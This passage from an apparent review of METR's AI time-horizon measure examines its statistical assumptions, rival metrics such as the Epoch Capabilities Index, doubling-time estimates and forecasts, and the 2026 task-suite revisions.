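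In METR's data, the reduction was usually smaller. For the median model in TH1.1, it was a factor of about 1.6. Zhao found no model whose 95% confidence interval included only falling failure rates. For all five leading models in TH1.0, the interval included only rising rates, even when Zhao compared only attempts from different batches so that a fault in one batch couldn't make the results look alike. The TH1.1 result was weaker, because none of the ten leading models had an interval that ruled out a constant rate when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

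The test assumes that attempts at the same task are independent and that the spread of difficulty doesn't change with task length. Drawing conclusions from it about what happens during a task also requires assuming that a long task is like a short one that continues for longer. METR never tests the same task at several lengths, so its data can't show whether agents' mistakes accumulate or longer tasks are harder in ways that human time doesn't capture.

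### Comparing AI with people's own success rates

People fail more often on longer tasks too, so holding AI to 80% or 99% at every length may demand more than people achieve. One proposal is to drop the fixed cutoff and find the task length at which an AI's success rate falls below that of METR's baseliners. In practice, this means fitting a logistic curve to each and finding where the two cross:

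log *t* = (*β*₁ log *h*₁ − *β*₂ log *h*₂)/(*β*₁ − *β*₂)

The AI's slope and 50% horizon are *β*₁ and *h*₁, and the humans' are *β*₂ and *h*₂. When the slopes are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero, so the answer becomes very large.

If an AI has a 50% horizon of five hours and a slope of 0.6, and people have a 50% horizon of an hour and a half and a slope of 0.4, the two curves cross at a task length of 56 hours. If the people's slope is 0.5 instead, they cross at 86 days, and if it is 0.55, at about 320 years.

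For Claude Opus 4.5, the method gave a time horizon of 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The proposal's author warned against taking the figure literally and said it showed the need for better human baselines. The horizon fell to 35.9 minutes when the calculation assumed that people with better incentives would do about twice as well on METR's longest tasks.

A critic suspected that the huge figure came partly from Opus 4.5 doing surprisingly badly on some tasks far below its time horizon. This is plausible, because failures on easy tasks flatten the AI's curve and bring its slope closer to the humans'. A model can therefore get a higher figure by being less reliable on easy tasks.

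The author argued more broadly that fixed cutoffs understate how quickly AI is catching up with people, and that better baselines would delay the crossover only from early to late 2026. But the human curve comes from METR's baseliners, whose time horizon Kwa and colleagues consider artificially low because of how they were paid. A fair comparison would need people with a reason to finish every task, and enough of them attempting long tasks to measure their success rate directly.

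## Whether human time tracks difficulty for AI

METR's time horizons depend on the assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Making a task ten times longer should then add the same amount of difficulty whether it goes from 3 minutes to 30 or from 30 minutes to five hours. If the success curve has a slope of 0.6, a model with a three-minute time horizon should succeed on 20% of 30-minute tasks, and a model with a 30-minute horizon should succeed on 20% of five-hour tasks.

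Ordinary item-response theory estimates difficulty from the test results, so it doesn't assume that human time tracks difficulty for AI. Kwa and colleagues instead set each task's difficulty by its human time before fitting anything. If a five-minute task is as hard for AI as most half-hour tasks, their formula still treats it as a five-minute task.

### How closely success follows human time

Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all their models and compared it with the logarithm of human time. They report an R² of about 0.8, so human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success. They take the remaining variation as a sign that other factors also substantially affect difficulty.

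*How to game the METR plot* objects that the straight line fits well only for the SWAA tasks, which take less than a minute. For longer tasks, which largely determine the time horizons of recent models, it predicts that a fitted line would be almost vertical, with a very low R². It bases this prediction on a judgement by eye and expresses uncertainty about how much it matters for the time horizons.

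The overall R² between human time and model success could be high even if human time predicted little within the SWAA or HCAST task sets. In the 2025 data, models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 97% to 100% of SWAA tasks but only 23% to 58% of HCAST tasks. Because HCAST tasks are also much longer, the gap between the two sets would produce a strong overall correlation.

In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (January 2026), Kwa mentions a case where human time doesn't seem to track difficulty for AI. SWE-Lancer is a benchmark of real freelance software jobs, and a job's price should be a decent stand-in for the hours it takes an engineer. OpenAI found that price didn't correlate with a model's success rate, and Kwa still doesn't know why.

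### Letting the line bend

In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the straight-line assumption on METR's results for 26 AI models and the 228 tasks of TH1.1. Their starting point was the version of METR's curve in which all models share a slope:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *β* log *t*

Here *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the human time, *β* is the shared slope and *a* is the model's ability. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success.

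Their first alternative replaces log *t* with *f*(log *t*), where *f* is a non-decreasing spline. All 26 models share this curve, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. If METR's assumption is right, the curve should be a straight line.

The second alternative is a full item-response model, in which each task has its own difficulty, *d*:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *βd*

*d* = *f*(log *t*) + family effect + task effect

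The family effect measures how much harder or easier a group of similar tasks is for AI than expected from their lengths. The task effect does the same for a single task. Both average zero, and their typical size can change with task length. Repeated attempts at a task tend to have the same result, so the model gives each attempt less weight when there are many.

Nguyen and Fithian get a time horizon from this second version by averaging the success rate over the spread of difficulty among new tasks of a given length. This matches Moss's marginal definition.

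Like METR, Nguyen and Fithian tested all three versions on task families left out of the fitting. They divided the 79 families into five groups and predicted the results in each group after fitting each version to the other four. They scored the predicted probabilities by squared error and by the logarithmic measure METR uses for fitting. They used two other measures to score the 50% and 80% time horizons directly.

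The 80% score, for example, adds a penalty of 0.8 whenever a model fails a task shorter than its estimated 80% horizon, and a penalty of 0.2 whenever it passes a longer one. The total is lowest when the estimate is the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, because a longer estimate incurs too many of the large penalties and a shorter one too many of the small ones.

Nguyen and Fithian calculated each score with three sets of weights: one that counts every task equally, one that counts every family equally, and METR's square-root compromise. Both of their versions scored better than the straight line in all 12 resulting comparisons.

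Much of the improvement came from six GPT-4-era models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their new 50% horizons fell outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals. METR's March analysis, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), had called this relatively unlikely, but it had not yet explored letting difficulty differ from human time.

The three versions give nearly the same curve for the strongest models, so bending the line helps little in determining how long their time horizons are. The evidence that the new versions predict better is also much stronger for the 26 models together than for any one of them. For most individual models, the uncertainty is too large to show an improvement.

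### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The fitted curve is nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. On average, a 25-minute task is hardly any harder for AI than a three-minute one. A model therefore needs to improve much less to extend its time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours. METR's plot shows both improvements as the same vertical distance, which would represent about 23 months of progress at one doubling every seven months.

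One possible cause is the time baseliners spent reading instructions and working out how to submit answers. This overhead can flatten the curve only if it varies between tasks. Some tasks then look long only because people needed time to read the instructions, which may be no obstacle for AI. Constant overhead would make the curve steeper. If every task had 5 minutes of it, tasks with 1 and 10 minutes of real work would take 6 and 15 minutes, so a tenfold difference in work would look like a 2.5-fold difference in time.

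Nguyen and Fithian treat the recorded human times as correct, but random errors in those times would also flatten the curve. However, METR relies most heavily on rough estimates for the longest tasks, where the curve is not flat, so such errors probably don't explain all of the flattening.

The switch from SWAA to HCAST tasks may also help explain the flat stretch, which begins around the gap between the two sets, where success rates drop suddenly. SWAA tasks are single questions, but even a two-minute HCAST task requires a model to work as an agent. Early models were bad at this, so they may have failed two-minute and twenty-minute tasks for the same reason.

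### Predictiveness and comparability

Nguyen and Fithian propose two tests of whether a difference between time horizons means what it seems to. The first is *predictiveness*, how well human time predicts AI success.

Suppose one model has a time horizon of 4 minutes and succeeds on 46% of 15-minute tasks. Another has a time horizon of 15 minutes and succeeds on 54% of 4-minute tasks. The second model's horizon is almost four times as long, but it succeeds only 4 percentage points more often on tasks of either length. Calling this a large advance in capability would be misleading.

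Across METR's suite as a whole, human time strongly predicts how difficult a task is for AI, and the relationship is weak only in the flat stretch. Researchers have found that human time is a weak predictor throughout for some other kinds of work, including tasks about videos and a broad range of labour-market tasks.

The second test is *comparability*, meaning whether the same multiple of time horizon represents the same improvement everywhere. In the range where the curve is close to straight, with a slope of 0.6, a model with a five-hour horizon succeeds on 80% of 30-minute tasks and 50% of five-hour tasks, while a model with a 30-minute horizon succeeds on 50% and 20%. Two models with horizons of 3 and 30 minutes also differ by a factor of ten, but their success rates are much closer together because of the flat stretch.

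To make such problems visible, Nguyen and Fithian plot each model's predicted success rate at seven fixed task lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against its release date. The lines for 4-minute and 15-minute tasks are close together, which shows that the difference between those lengths reveals little about what a model can do. This plot is less intuitive than METR's, and any exponential growth is harder to see in it.

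The two tests don't cover much of what critics dispute. Nguyen and Fithian assume that METR's tasks represent real work, that ability and difficulty can each be described by one number, and that human time is meaningful and well measured.

The tests could matter more for long tasks. No task in TH1.1 takes people more than 30 hours, and there's no particular reason for the straight line to continue beyond that. If week-long tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than day-long ones, a small improvement could extend a model's true time horizon from a day to a week. If difficulty instead rose steeply beyond one day, true horizons could almost stop growing while estimates based on a straight line continued to rise.

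According to Nguyen and Fithian, checks on a straight-line model would miss both changes, but a plot of each task's estimated difficulty against its human time would show them. Such a plot needs enough long tasks with reliable human times, which METR has struggled to get even for eight-hour tasks. METR's forecast of a one-month time horizon therefore depends on the line continuing through task lengths at which nobody has been able to check it.

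### An ability scale labelled in hours

The item-response model also gives each AI model an ability score that isn't expressed in human time. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled these scores, choosing the zero point and unit size that best fit METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale. The rescaled scores were almost identical to METR's plot, with an R² of 0.996, and visibly closer to it than the time horizons from the same item-response model. Rescaling can't force such a match because it doesn't change the relative spacing of the scores.

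The match makes sense given how each method calculates a time horizon. With a straight line, the logarithm of the time horizon is the ability score divided by the slope. With a bent line, an extra step uses the curve in reverse to convert ability into human time. Leaving out that step gives METR's plot. A model's ability score depends on its results on every task, so a flat stretch that covers only some tasks has little effect on the score.

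METR's method may therefore measure general ability on the suite better than it measures time. Nguyen and Fithian argue that anyone who accepts the bend shouldn't call the result a time horizon, although it could still be a valuable measure of ability. Their analysis casts doubt on the labels on the vertical axis of METR's plot, especially between 2 and 30 minutes, but doesn't challenge the plot's steady rise.

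Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, found something similar with a simpler method that uses no human times. A graph of the share of METR's tasks each model solves looks much like the time-horizon plot on its logarithmic scale, and each additional six percentage points corresponds to about one doubling of the time horizon. This is expected from the formula, because when all models attempt the same tasks, their total scores contain almost all the information about their ability.

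### Is capability growing exponentially?

Lewis goes further and argues that no existing measure can show how fast AI capability is growing. Calling growth exponential, or one advance larger than another, requires a scale on which each additional unit represents the same increase. The Celsius scale has this property, but test scores don't have it as measures of skill. Someone who gets six out of ten in a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets four, but not 50% better.

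Lewis objects that the time a task takes humans may grow exponentially with its difficulty. An adult who knows the multiplication table can answer a question from it at once, but might need weeks with textbooks to answer a doctoral exam question that a mathematics student could solve far sooner. Few people would conclude that the student is thousands of times better at maths. Psychologists' models of how long people take to answer test questions commonly have this exponential form. If human time does grow this way, time horizons would grow exponentially even if AI ability rose at a steady rate.

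Lewis compares two releases to show what follows from treating hours as a direct measure of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 53 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 11 hours 59 minutes. The increase of 7 hours 6 minutes is greater than Opus 4.5's entire time horizon, so on this reading, one update added more capability than all previous AI research combined.

Lewis concedes that this comparison may be unfair, because the estimates for these models are very uncertain and the increase in the 80% horizon was only about 40% of all the growth before it. But any quantity that doubles steadily produces similar comparisons, since each doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth combined. By the same measure, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

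A defender of time horizons could answer that employers pay for work by the hour, so an AI that can do tasks twice as long may be about twice as useful. Lewis finds this argument reasonable but thinks time horizons are too loosely linked to economic value to support it. Lewis regards economic measures such as revenue and unemployment as the least bad summary of AI progress, because people already know why they matter. Their results are mixed, however, since AI companies' revenue is growing roughly exponentially while any effect on employment is hard to see.

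The argument is strongest against the claim that AI becomes twice as capable whenever its time horizon doubles. Dividing every time horizon by ten to allow for messier work wouldn't answer it, because the ratios between them would stay the same. A forecast that AI will reach a one-month time horizon by a certain date is less vulnerable, because it concerns task length and doesn't need a scale of capability. But it is still open to Nguyen and Fithian's point that the relationship between human time and difficulty may change for longer tasks.

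### Giving up human time: the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids the question of human time by leaving it out. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, introduced the method behind it, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number for each model. They worked at the research organisation Epoch AI and at Google DeepMind. Their formula resembles METR's:

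score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The software estimates all three from the scores, treating each benchmark much as item-response theory treats a single question. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

This approach can use any benchmark scored between 0% and 100%, without paying anyone to attempt its problems. It can also compare models that have never taken the same test, as long as other models and benchmarks connect them. When models saturate one benchmark, harder ones can replace it, whereas METR has to build and time longer tasks to get the same result.

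The drawback of the index is that its scores have no meaning on their own. GPT-5 scored about 2.65 in the original paper, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear what this number means. Epoch AI later rescaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, but these values are equally arbitrary.

To make their scores easier to interpret, Ho and colleagues converted them into METR's time horizons. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon for about 60% of the models METR had measured, then tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The resulting formula is

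time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

This gives about 181 minutes for GPT-5, compared with METR's estimate of 137. When Epoch's index launched, a five-point gain on the rescaled version corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so a straight line on Epoch's graph and an exponential curve on METR's can describe the same progress.

The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is not strictly true. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. METR's narrower suite partly avoids this problem but is less informative about abilities outside software.

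Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that these equal steps come from the choice of formula, which assumes that every benchmark's scores follow a curve of the same shape. Lewis acknowledges that using another reasonable curve makes little difference to the overall trend. The more serious concern is that people design new benchmarks to distinguish between the models available at the time, so the measure changes along with the models.

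Both measures show progress speeding up in 2024, and Lewis suspects this is partly an artefact. Models that reason at length before answering appeared around then, as did many new benchmarks for mathematics, coding and reasoning. In Epoch's data, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate strong models from weak ones about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier benchmarks.

Something similar may happen on METR's suite once models have mastered the SWAA tasks and further progress depends on HCAST. If a task requires 50 steps in a row to succeed, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes the task 36% of the time, and one at 99% completes it 61% of the time. Steady improvement on single steps could therefore look like a sudden acceleration. Lewis says the evidence for this explanation of Epoch's data is far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would also fit the data.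 But if the same kind of distortion affects both measures, their agreement about 2024 is weaker evidence of a real acceleration than it seems.

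## Estimating the doubling time

METR estimates the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the time horizons of the best models. This regression is far simpler than the one used to estimate the horizons, but its result depends heavily on which years it covers. METR's figures range from 212 days, in the first version of the 2025 paper, to 89 days for models released since 2024.

### From a slope to a doubling time

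The line has the formula

log *h* = *a* + *b* × release date

where *h* is a model's 50% time horizon and *b* is the slope. METR chooses *a* and *b* by ordinary least squares, which makes the squared vertical distances between the points and the line add up to as little as possible.

Each doubling of *h* adds log 2, or about 0.693, to log *h*, so the doubling time is 0.693 divided by *b*. In the conference version of the 2025 paper, *b* is about 0.00335 per day, which gives the doubling time of 207 days that Kwa and colleagues report.

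A time horizon that doubles every *D* days grows by a factor of 2^(365/*D*) in a year. This yearly growth factor is 3.6 for a doubling time of 196 days, 6.9 for 131 days and 17 for 89 days. Shortening the doubling time from 196 days to 89 cuts it by slightly more than half but makes the yearly growth factor almost five times as large.

The fit includes only frontier models, those whose time horizon was the longest measured when they came out. This keeps new, cheap models with short horizons from lowering the fitted line. The conference paper has twelve frontier models. Each model is dated to the day its developer first announced it. OpenAI no longer offered the original GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so METR tested the closest available substitutes and used the originals' dates.

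METR gives every model equal weight in the fit, even though some of its time-horizon estimates are much more precise than others. When Kwa and colleagues gave the more precise estimates more weight, the trend hardly changed.

METR doesn't measure every important model. Its results page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon, and METR warns readers not to treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. If an unmeasured model would have had the longest time horizon to date, a weaker model released later may wrongly count as a frontier model.

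METR calculates the confidence interval by refitting the line to the time horizons from each redrawn task suite. The interval shows how much the doubling time depends on the choice of tasks. Every redraw uses the same models, so the interval doesn't show how the trend might differ if companies had released other models or released them at other times.

METR estimates time horizons without using release dates, so its first regression would work just as well on models that had not improved at all. Nguyen and Fithian point out that the exponential growth is therefore a finding rather than an assumption of the method.

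### How the doubling time changes with the data

The table gives the doubling times METR published in January 2026, when it replaced TH1 with TH1.1, followed by the one Kinniment and colleagues reported in November.

| Models released | Tasks | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | TH1 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2019 | TH1.1, with the earliest models carried over from TH1 | 196 days | – | 3.6 times |
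| Since 2023 | TH1 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days | 4.6 times |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1 | 109 days | – | 10 times |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | – | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | TH2 | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | – | 10 times |

The start date affects the estimated doubling time most. Starting in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens it by 44% on TH1 tasks and by 55% on TH1.1 tasks.

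Changing the tasks has a smaller effect. The move from TH1 to TH1.1 cut the estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 by 21%. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but the number of doublings per year rose by 26%.

METR attributes the difference to lower time-horizon estimates for older models and higher estimates for newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so it now measures a slightly different trend.

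The two sets of models also differ, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured on TH1. This seems to explain little of the change, since nearly all of it remains when the models are the same. METR's comparison includes both estimates for six models that set records on release, from the first GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. A line through those six gives a doubling time of 172 days with the TH1 estimates and 137 days with the TH1.1 estimates, a drop of 20%.

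The new estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is inside the old confidence interval, but the change may still be more than noise. The interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks, so chance differences between them should be smaller than the interval implies.

The perfect agreement since 2019 is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because METR did not run GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on TH1.1 and both fits use the same estimates for them. Those estimates strongly affect the slope because they are at the far left of the plot. The points also follow a straight line slightly less closely than before, since the estimate for GPT-4 is now lower and those for the newest models are higher.

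The choice of models matters more over short periods, because a trend line fitted to a few points can tilt noticeably when one more is added at the end. For 2024, Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 143 days, while ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 185. The same post, written shortly after GPT-5 came out in August, estimated 135 days for 2025. By the following March, with more models and the new suite, Cotra gave about 3.5 months, or 107 days, for 2025.

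These differences greatly affect forecasts. Starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the time horizon would reach a month of human work (167 hours) in February 2028 if it doubled every 196 days, in June 2027 if it doubled every 131 days, and in January 2027 if it doubled every 89 days.

### Which errors change the slope

If all human times are off by the same factor, log *h* changes by the same amount for every model, so the line moves up or down but its slope stays the same.

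An error that grows with task length does tilt the line. Suppose that when METR records a time of *T*, the true time is proportional to *T*^0.9. Taking logarithms gives

log(true time) = 0.9 log *T* + constant

The time horizons change in the same way as the task times, so the slope is multiplied by 0.9 and the doubling time by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. A doubling time of 196 days becomes about 218 days.

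This 11% change requires a large error in the recorded times. If METR's times were right for one-minute tasks, it would have to be recording an hour for tasks that really take 40 minutes, and ten hours for tasks that take 5 hours 16 minutes. This helps explain why ErnestScribbler could change the time horizons a great deal but the doubling time by less than 10%.

The 196-day estimate could also be too high. If the true time were proportional to *T*^1.1, perhaps because people who know a project save proportionally more time on short tasks, the doubling time would be 178 days.

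Kwa and colleagues suspect an error of this kind in their results for SWE-bench Verified, where the doubling time was only about 70 days. If the annotators underestimated completion times mainly for the easiest tasks, the time horizons of weak models would be too short, and later progress would look faster than it was.

### Has progress sped up?

Kwa and colleagues raised the possibility of a faster trend from the start, but had little confidence in it because the period from 2024 to early 2025 had only seven frontier models. Extrapolating from the long-run trend, they estimated that AI would reach a one-month time horizon in mid-2029, while the faster trend made 2027 or even late 2026 plausible.

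By August 2025, ryan_greenblatt judged that progress that year had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, a smaller speedup than some arguments had suggested. Companies had greatly expanded *reinforcement learning*, training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeds, and one could have expected this to produce an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. The gains had come steadily, without a very large jump.

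The release of TH1.1 in January 2026 prompted a bolder estimate in *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post subtitled "Now 10x/Year". It argued that time horizons had grown about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. The tenfold figure comes from a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the post chose as a midpoint between three months for 2025 alone and four months for 2024 and 2025 together. METR's TH1.1 figures are 6.9 times a year since 2023 and 17 times a year since 2024, so "about ten" is a fair summary but not a precise measurement.

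The post acknowledged that the speed-up could reflect METR's choice of tasks, since AI companies put so much effort into coding. As a check, it found that progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index had also become roughly twice as fast in early 2024.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully. It fitted eight candidate trends to each of four measures of AI capability: Epoch's own index, the logarithm of METR's TH1.1 time horizons, a combination of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of machine-learning problems. The candidates included a single straight line, a line with one bend, several smooth curves that get steeper with time, and separate lines for *reasoning models* (which work through a problem at length before answering) and earlier models.

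Epoch AI then compared how well the candidates predicted later data. It fitted each one to the models released up to some date, predicted the results of models released in the next six months, and recorded the error. It repeated this after adding one more data point at a time. For METR's time horizons, the first fit used data up to January 2024.

The pair of lines predicted best on three of the four measures, including METR's. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models had. The result held when Epoch AI changed which models it included, such as by using only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

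If there was a jump, a single trend line fitted to models from before and after the jump would be steeper because of it, making a doubling time for models since 2024 partly misleading. The 89-day figure may therefore combine a lasting increase in speed with a one-time gain, in which case extrapolating it would count that gain again every year.

Epoch AI is cautious about the cause of the apparent acceleration. Around the time reasoning models appeared, companies were also doing more reinforcement learning and letting models use more computing power to answer each question, so the timing alone can't show which change was responsible. Several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, so the test favours some kind of acceleration but doesn't establish how fast progress is now.

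WeirdML V2 was the exception, as a single straight line predicted its results best. The test gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. But Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

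### Was reinforcement learning a temporary boost?

*METR Time Horizons* predicted that the fast growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to one doubling every seven months in 2027. When companies started scaling up reinforcement learning, it used a small part of their computing power, so they could multiply that part many times without spending much more in total. Once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

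Even a temporary boost would have a lasting effect. In two years, time horizons would double nearly seven times at 3.5 months per doubling, compared with between three and four times at seven months. They would end up about ten times as long as on the old trend, putting models about two years ahead of it. The post also says that companies got this gain without increasing their computing power any faster than before, and that this suggests progress depends less on computing power than many people had thought.

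A commenter saw signs that growth in the 80% time horizons was slowing. They thought these horizons had stagnated after GPT-4, risen sharply as reinforcement learning expanded, and returned to their earlier slope after o3. The published estimates give this some support. Between o3 and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon on TH1.1 doubled about every 115 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 163 days, rising from 20 to about 70 minutes, although the 20-minute figure comes from the older TH1 tasks. Another commenter suggested that noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons. However, METR's fitting method probably makes recent models' 80% horizons too short, so the apparent slowdown could be an artefact.

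The expected slowdown had not clearly appeared by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days), almost exactly the pace that the post had considered temporary. This is longer than the 89 days METR found on TH1.1, but the two estimates use different tasks and different sets of models, so the difference is poor evidence that progress has slowed.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR, in its assessment of Anthropic, found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Progress in that earlier period was already fast. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and it found no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

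If this is right, the argument about computing budgets leaves out a source of growth that gets stronger as models improve. But the finding concerns one company, its estimate spans a wide range, and it relies largely on evidence that outsiders can't see. Kwa and colleagues had already said that automating AI research might speed up the trend and that limits on computing power might slow it down. Both effects could occur at the same time.

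### Exponential growth or something faster?

A doubling time has a single value only if growth is exponential. METR compared exponential growth with two alternatives, using AI models released between early 2019 and March 2025. In *linear* growth, the time horizon increases by the same number of minutes each year. In *hyperbolic* growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the time horizon becomes infinite on a particular date. METR found that the exponential curve fit the data much better than either alternative.

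METR doesn't fit an S-shaped curve, which would eventually level off, because the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential and METR has seen no sign of levelling off. If it did fit one, tiny differences in the data could produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

METR made the comparison before most of the recent acceleration. In *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Moss used the TH1.1 results, which start in 2023, and found that the data are no longer enough to identify the shape of the trend. Moss modelled each AI model's ability as a function of its release date. In Moss's statistical model, task difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task, so a straight line for ability means exponential growth in the time horizon. Moss compared the straight line with a quadratic curve, a power law and a saturating curve,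 which approaches a ceiling.

All four were about equally accurate at predicting results left out of the fitting. The straight line gave a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% range 3.7 to 5.1), which matches METR's 131 days. The four differ much more in their forecasts. The table shows the average predicted date on which the 50% time horizon reaches each length, followed by the 95% range.

| Shape of the trend in ability | One month of work | 125 years of work |
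|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss included a 125-year horizon because the AI Futures Project's forecasts use it to mark the arrival of an AI that can take over coding. The three curves that keep rising reach a one-month horizon within ten months of each other, but the straight line and the quadratic reach 125 years more than two and a half years apart. The curve's shape matters less for near-term forecasts because the curves have had little time to separate.

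Moss also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a specific date. The estimated date barely moved from Moss's starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date. The power law allowed for growth either faster or slower than exponential, but the results gave no support to slower growth.

Kwa objected that data going back to GPT-2 would narrow the choice. He expected a straight line or a power law that bends slightly upward to fit the whole period best. Moss then refitted the four curves to TH1 and TH1.1 together, and they came out even closer to each other. None of them followed the data well around the kink where progress speeds up. Moss thought two straight lines meeting around the release of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, would look better but didn't test this. That shape would resemble the pair of lines that did best in Epoch AI's comparison, but without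 the jump.

Moss prefers to leave out the early models, since data on GPT-2 adds little to a forecast for 2028. That is reasonable if the speed-up around 2024 was permanent, but if it was temporary, growth might return to the pace of the early models, and a forecast that ignores them will overestimate growth.

Cotra gives a reason why time horizons might grow faster than exponentially once they reach weeks. A month-long software project is easier to divide among several people than an hour of debugging, and she suspects that many such projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks at most. If so, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size, with some copies managing and others doing the tasks.

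Cotra doubts this would fully work. She guesses that dividing a six-month project into parts that people could complete without seeing the whole could itself take two months. Her colleague Tom Cunningham proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long a large team would need to do it. That time would grow more slowly once the work can be divided. For METR's tasks, which took up to about a day in early 2026, team time and solo time had been about the same.

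### A forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of 2026. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40 hours. At the time, Opus 4.5 held the record, at about five hours.

She had mainly relied on a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours, and had added a little in case the trend had sped up. In March she worked out what the different doubling times would have implied:

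| Trend | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025, first version of the paper | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024, first version of the paper | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

All three forecasts are slightly too low because she counted from the start of January instead of 24 November, when Opus 4.5 came out. Including the missing weeks would raise the first forecast to about 18.5 hours.

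When Cotra did these calculations, Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours and ten months of the year remained. She no longer found it very plausible that agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. She now guessed that the time horizon would be more than 100 hours by then, if METR could measure it. A doubling time of 3.5 months, starting from 12 hours in early February, gives about the same figure. She concluded that she would have done better to extrapolate from the previous year than from the previous seven.

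In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks. That is close to Cotra's January median, which she had abandoned as much too conservative, and about a quarter of her March figure.

The comparison is an imperfect test of both forecasts. Cotra's guess of 100 hours was for tasks like those in METR's existing suite, and a model can have a shorter time horizon on harder tasks. Going from Opus 4.5's 5 hours 20 minutes on TH1.1 to 27 hours on the new suite a year later would also mean a doubling time of about five months, longer than the 3.6 months METR measured. The change of tasks may therefore hide some of the progress since Opus 4.5, and the January forecast may have been nearly right partly because METR made its test harder.

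## Revisions of the task suite and re-estimated models

METR replaced its task suite twice in 2026, in January and in November, because the tasks were becoming too easy for the best models. Each replacement also changed what a time horizon measures. After the January revision, one old model's estimated horizon fell by more than half and another's rose by more than half, although neither model had changed.

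### What TH1.1 changed

By the end of 2025, TH1 could barely measure Claude Opus 4.5. Only 14 of TH1's 170 tasks took people eight hours or more, and the upper limit of the confidence interval for the model's time horizon was 4.4 times the estimate. METR added 73 HCAST tasks that it had left out of the 2025 paper and that had since passed its quality checks.

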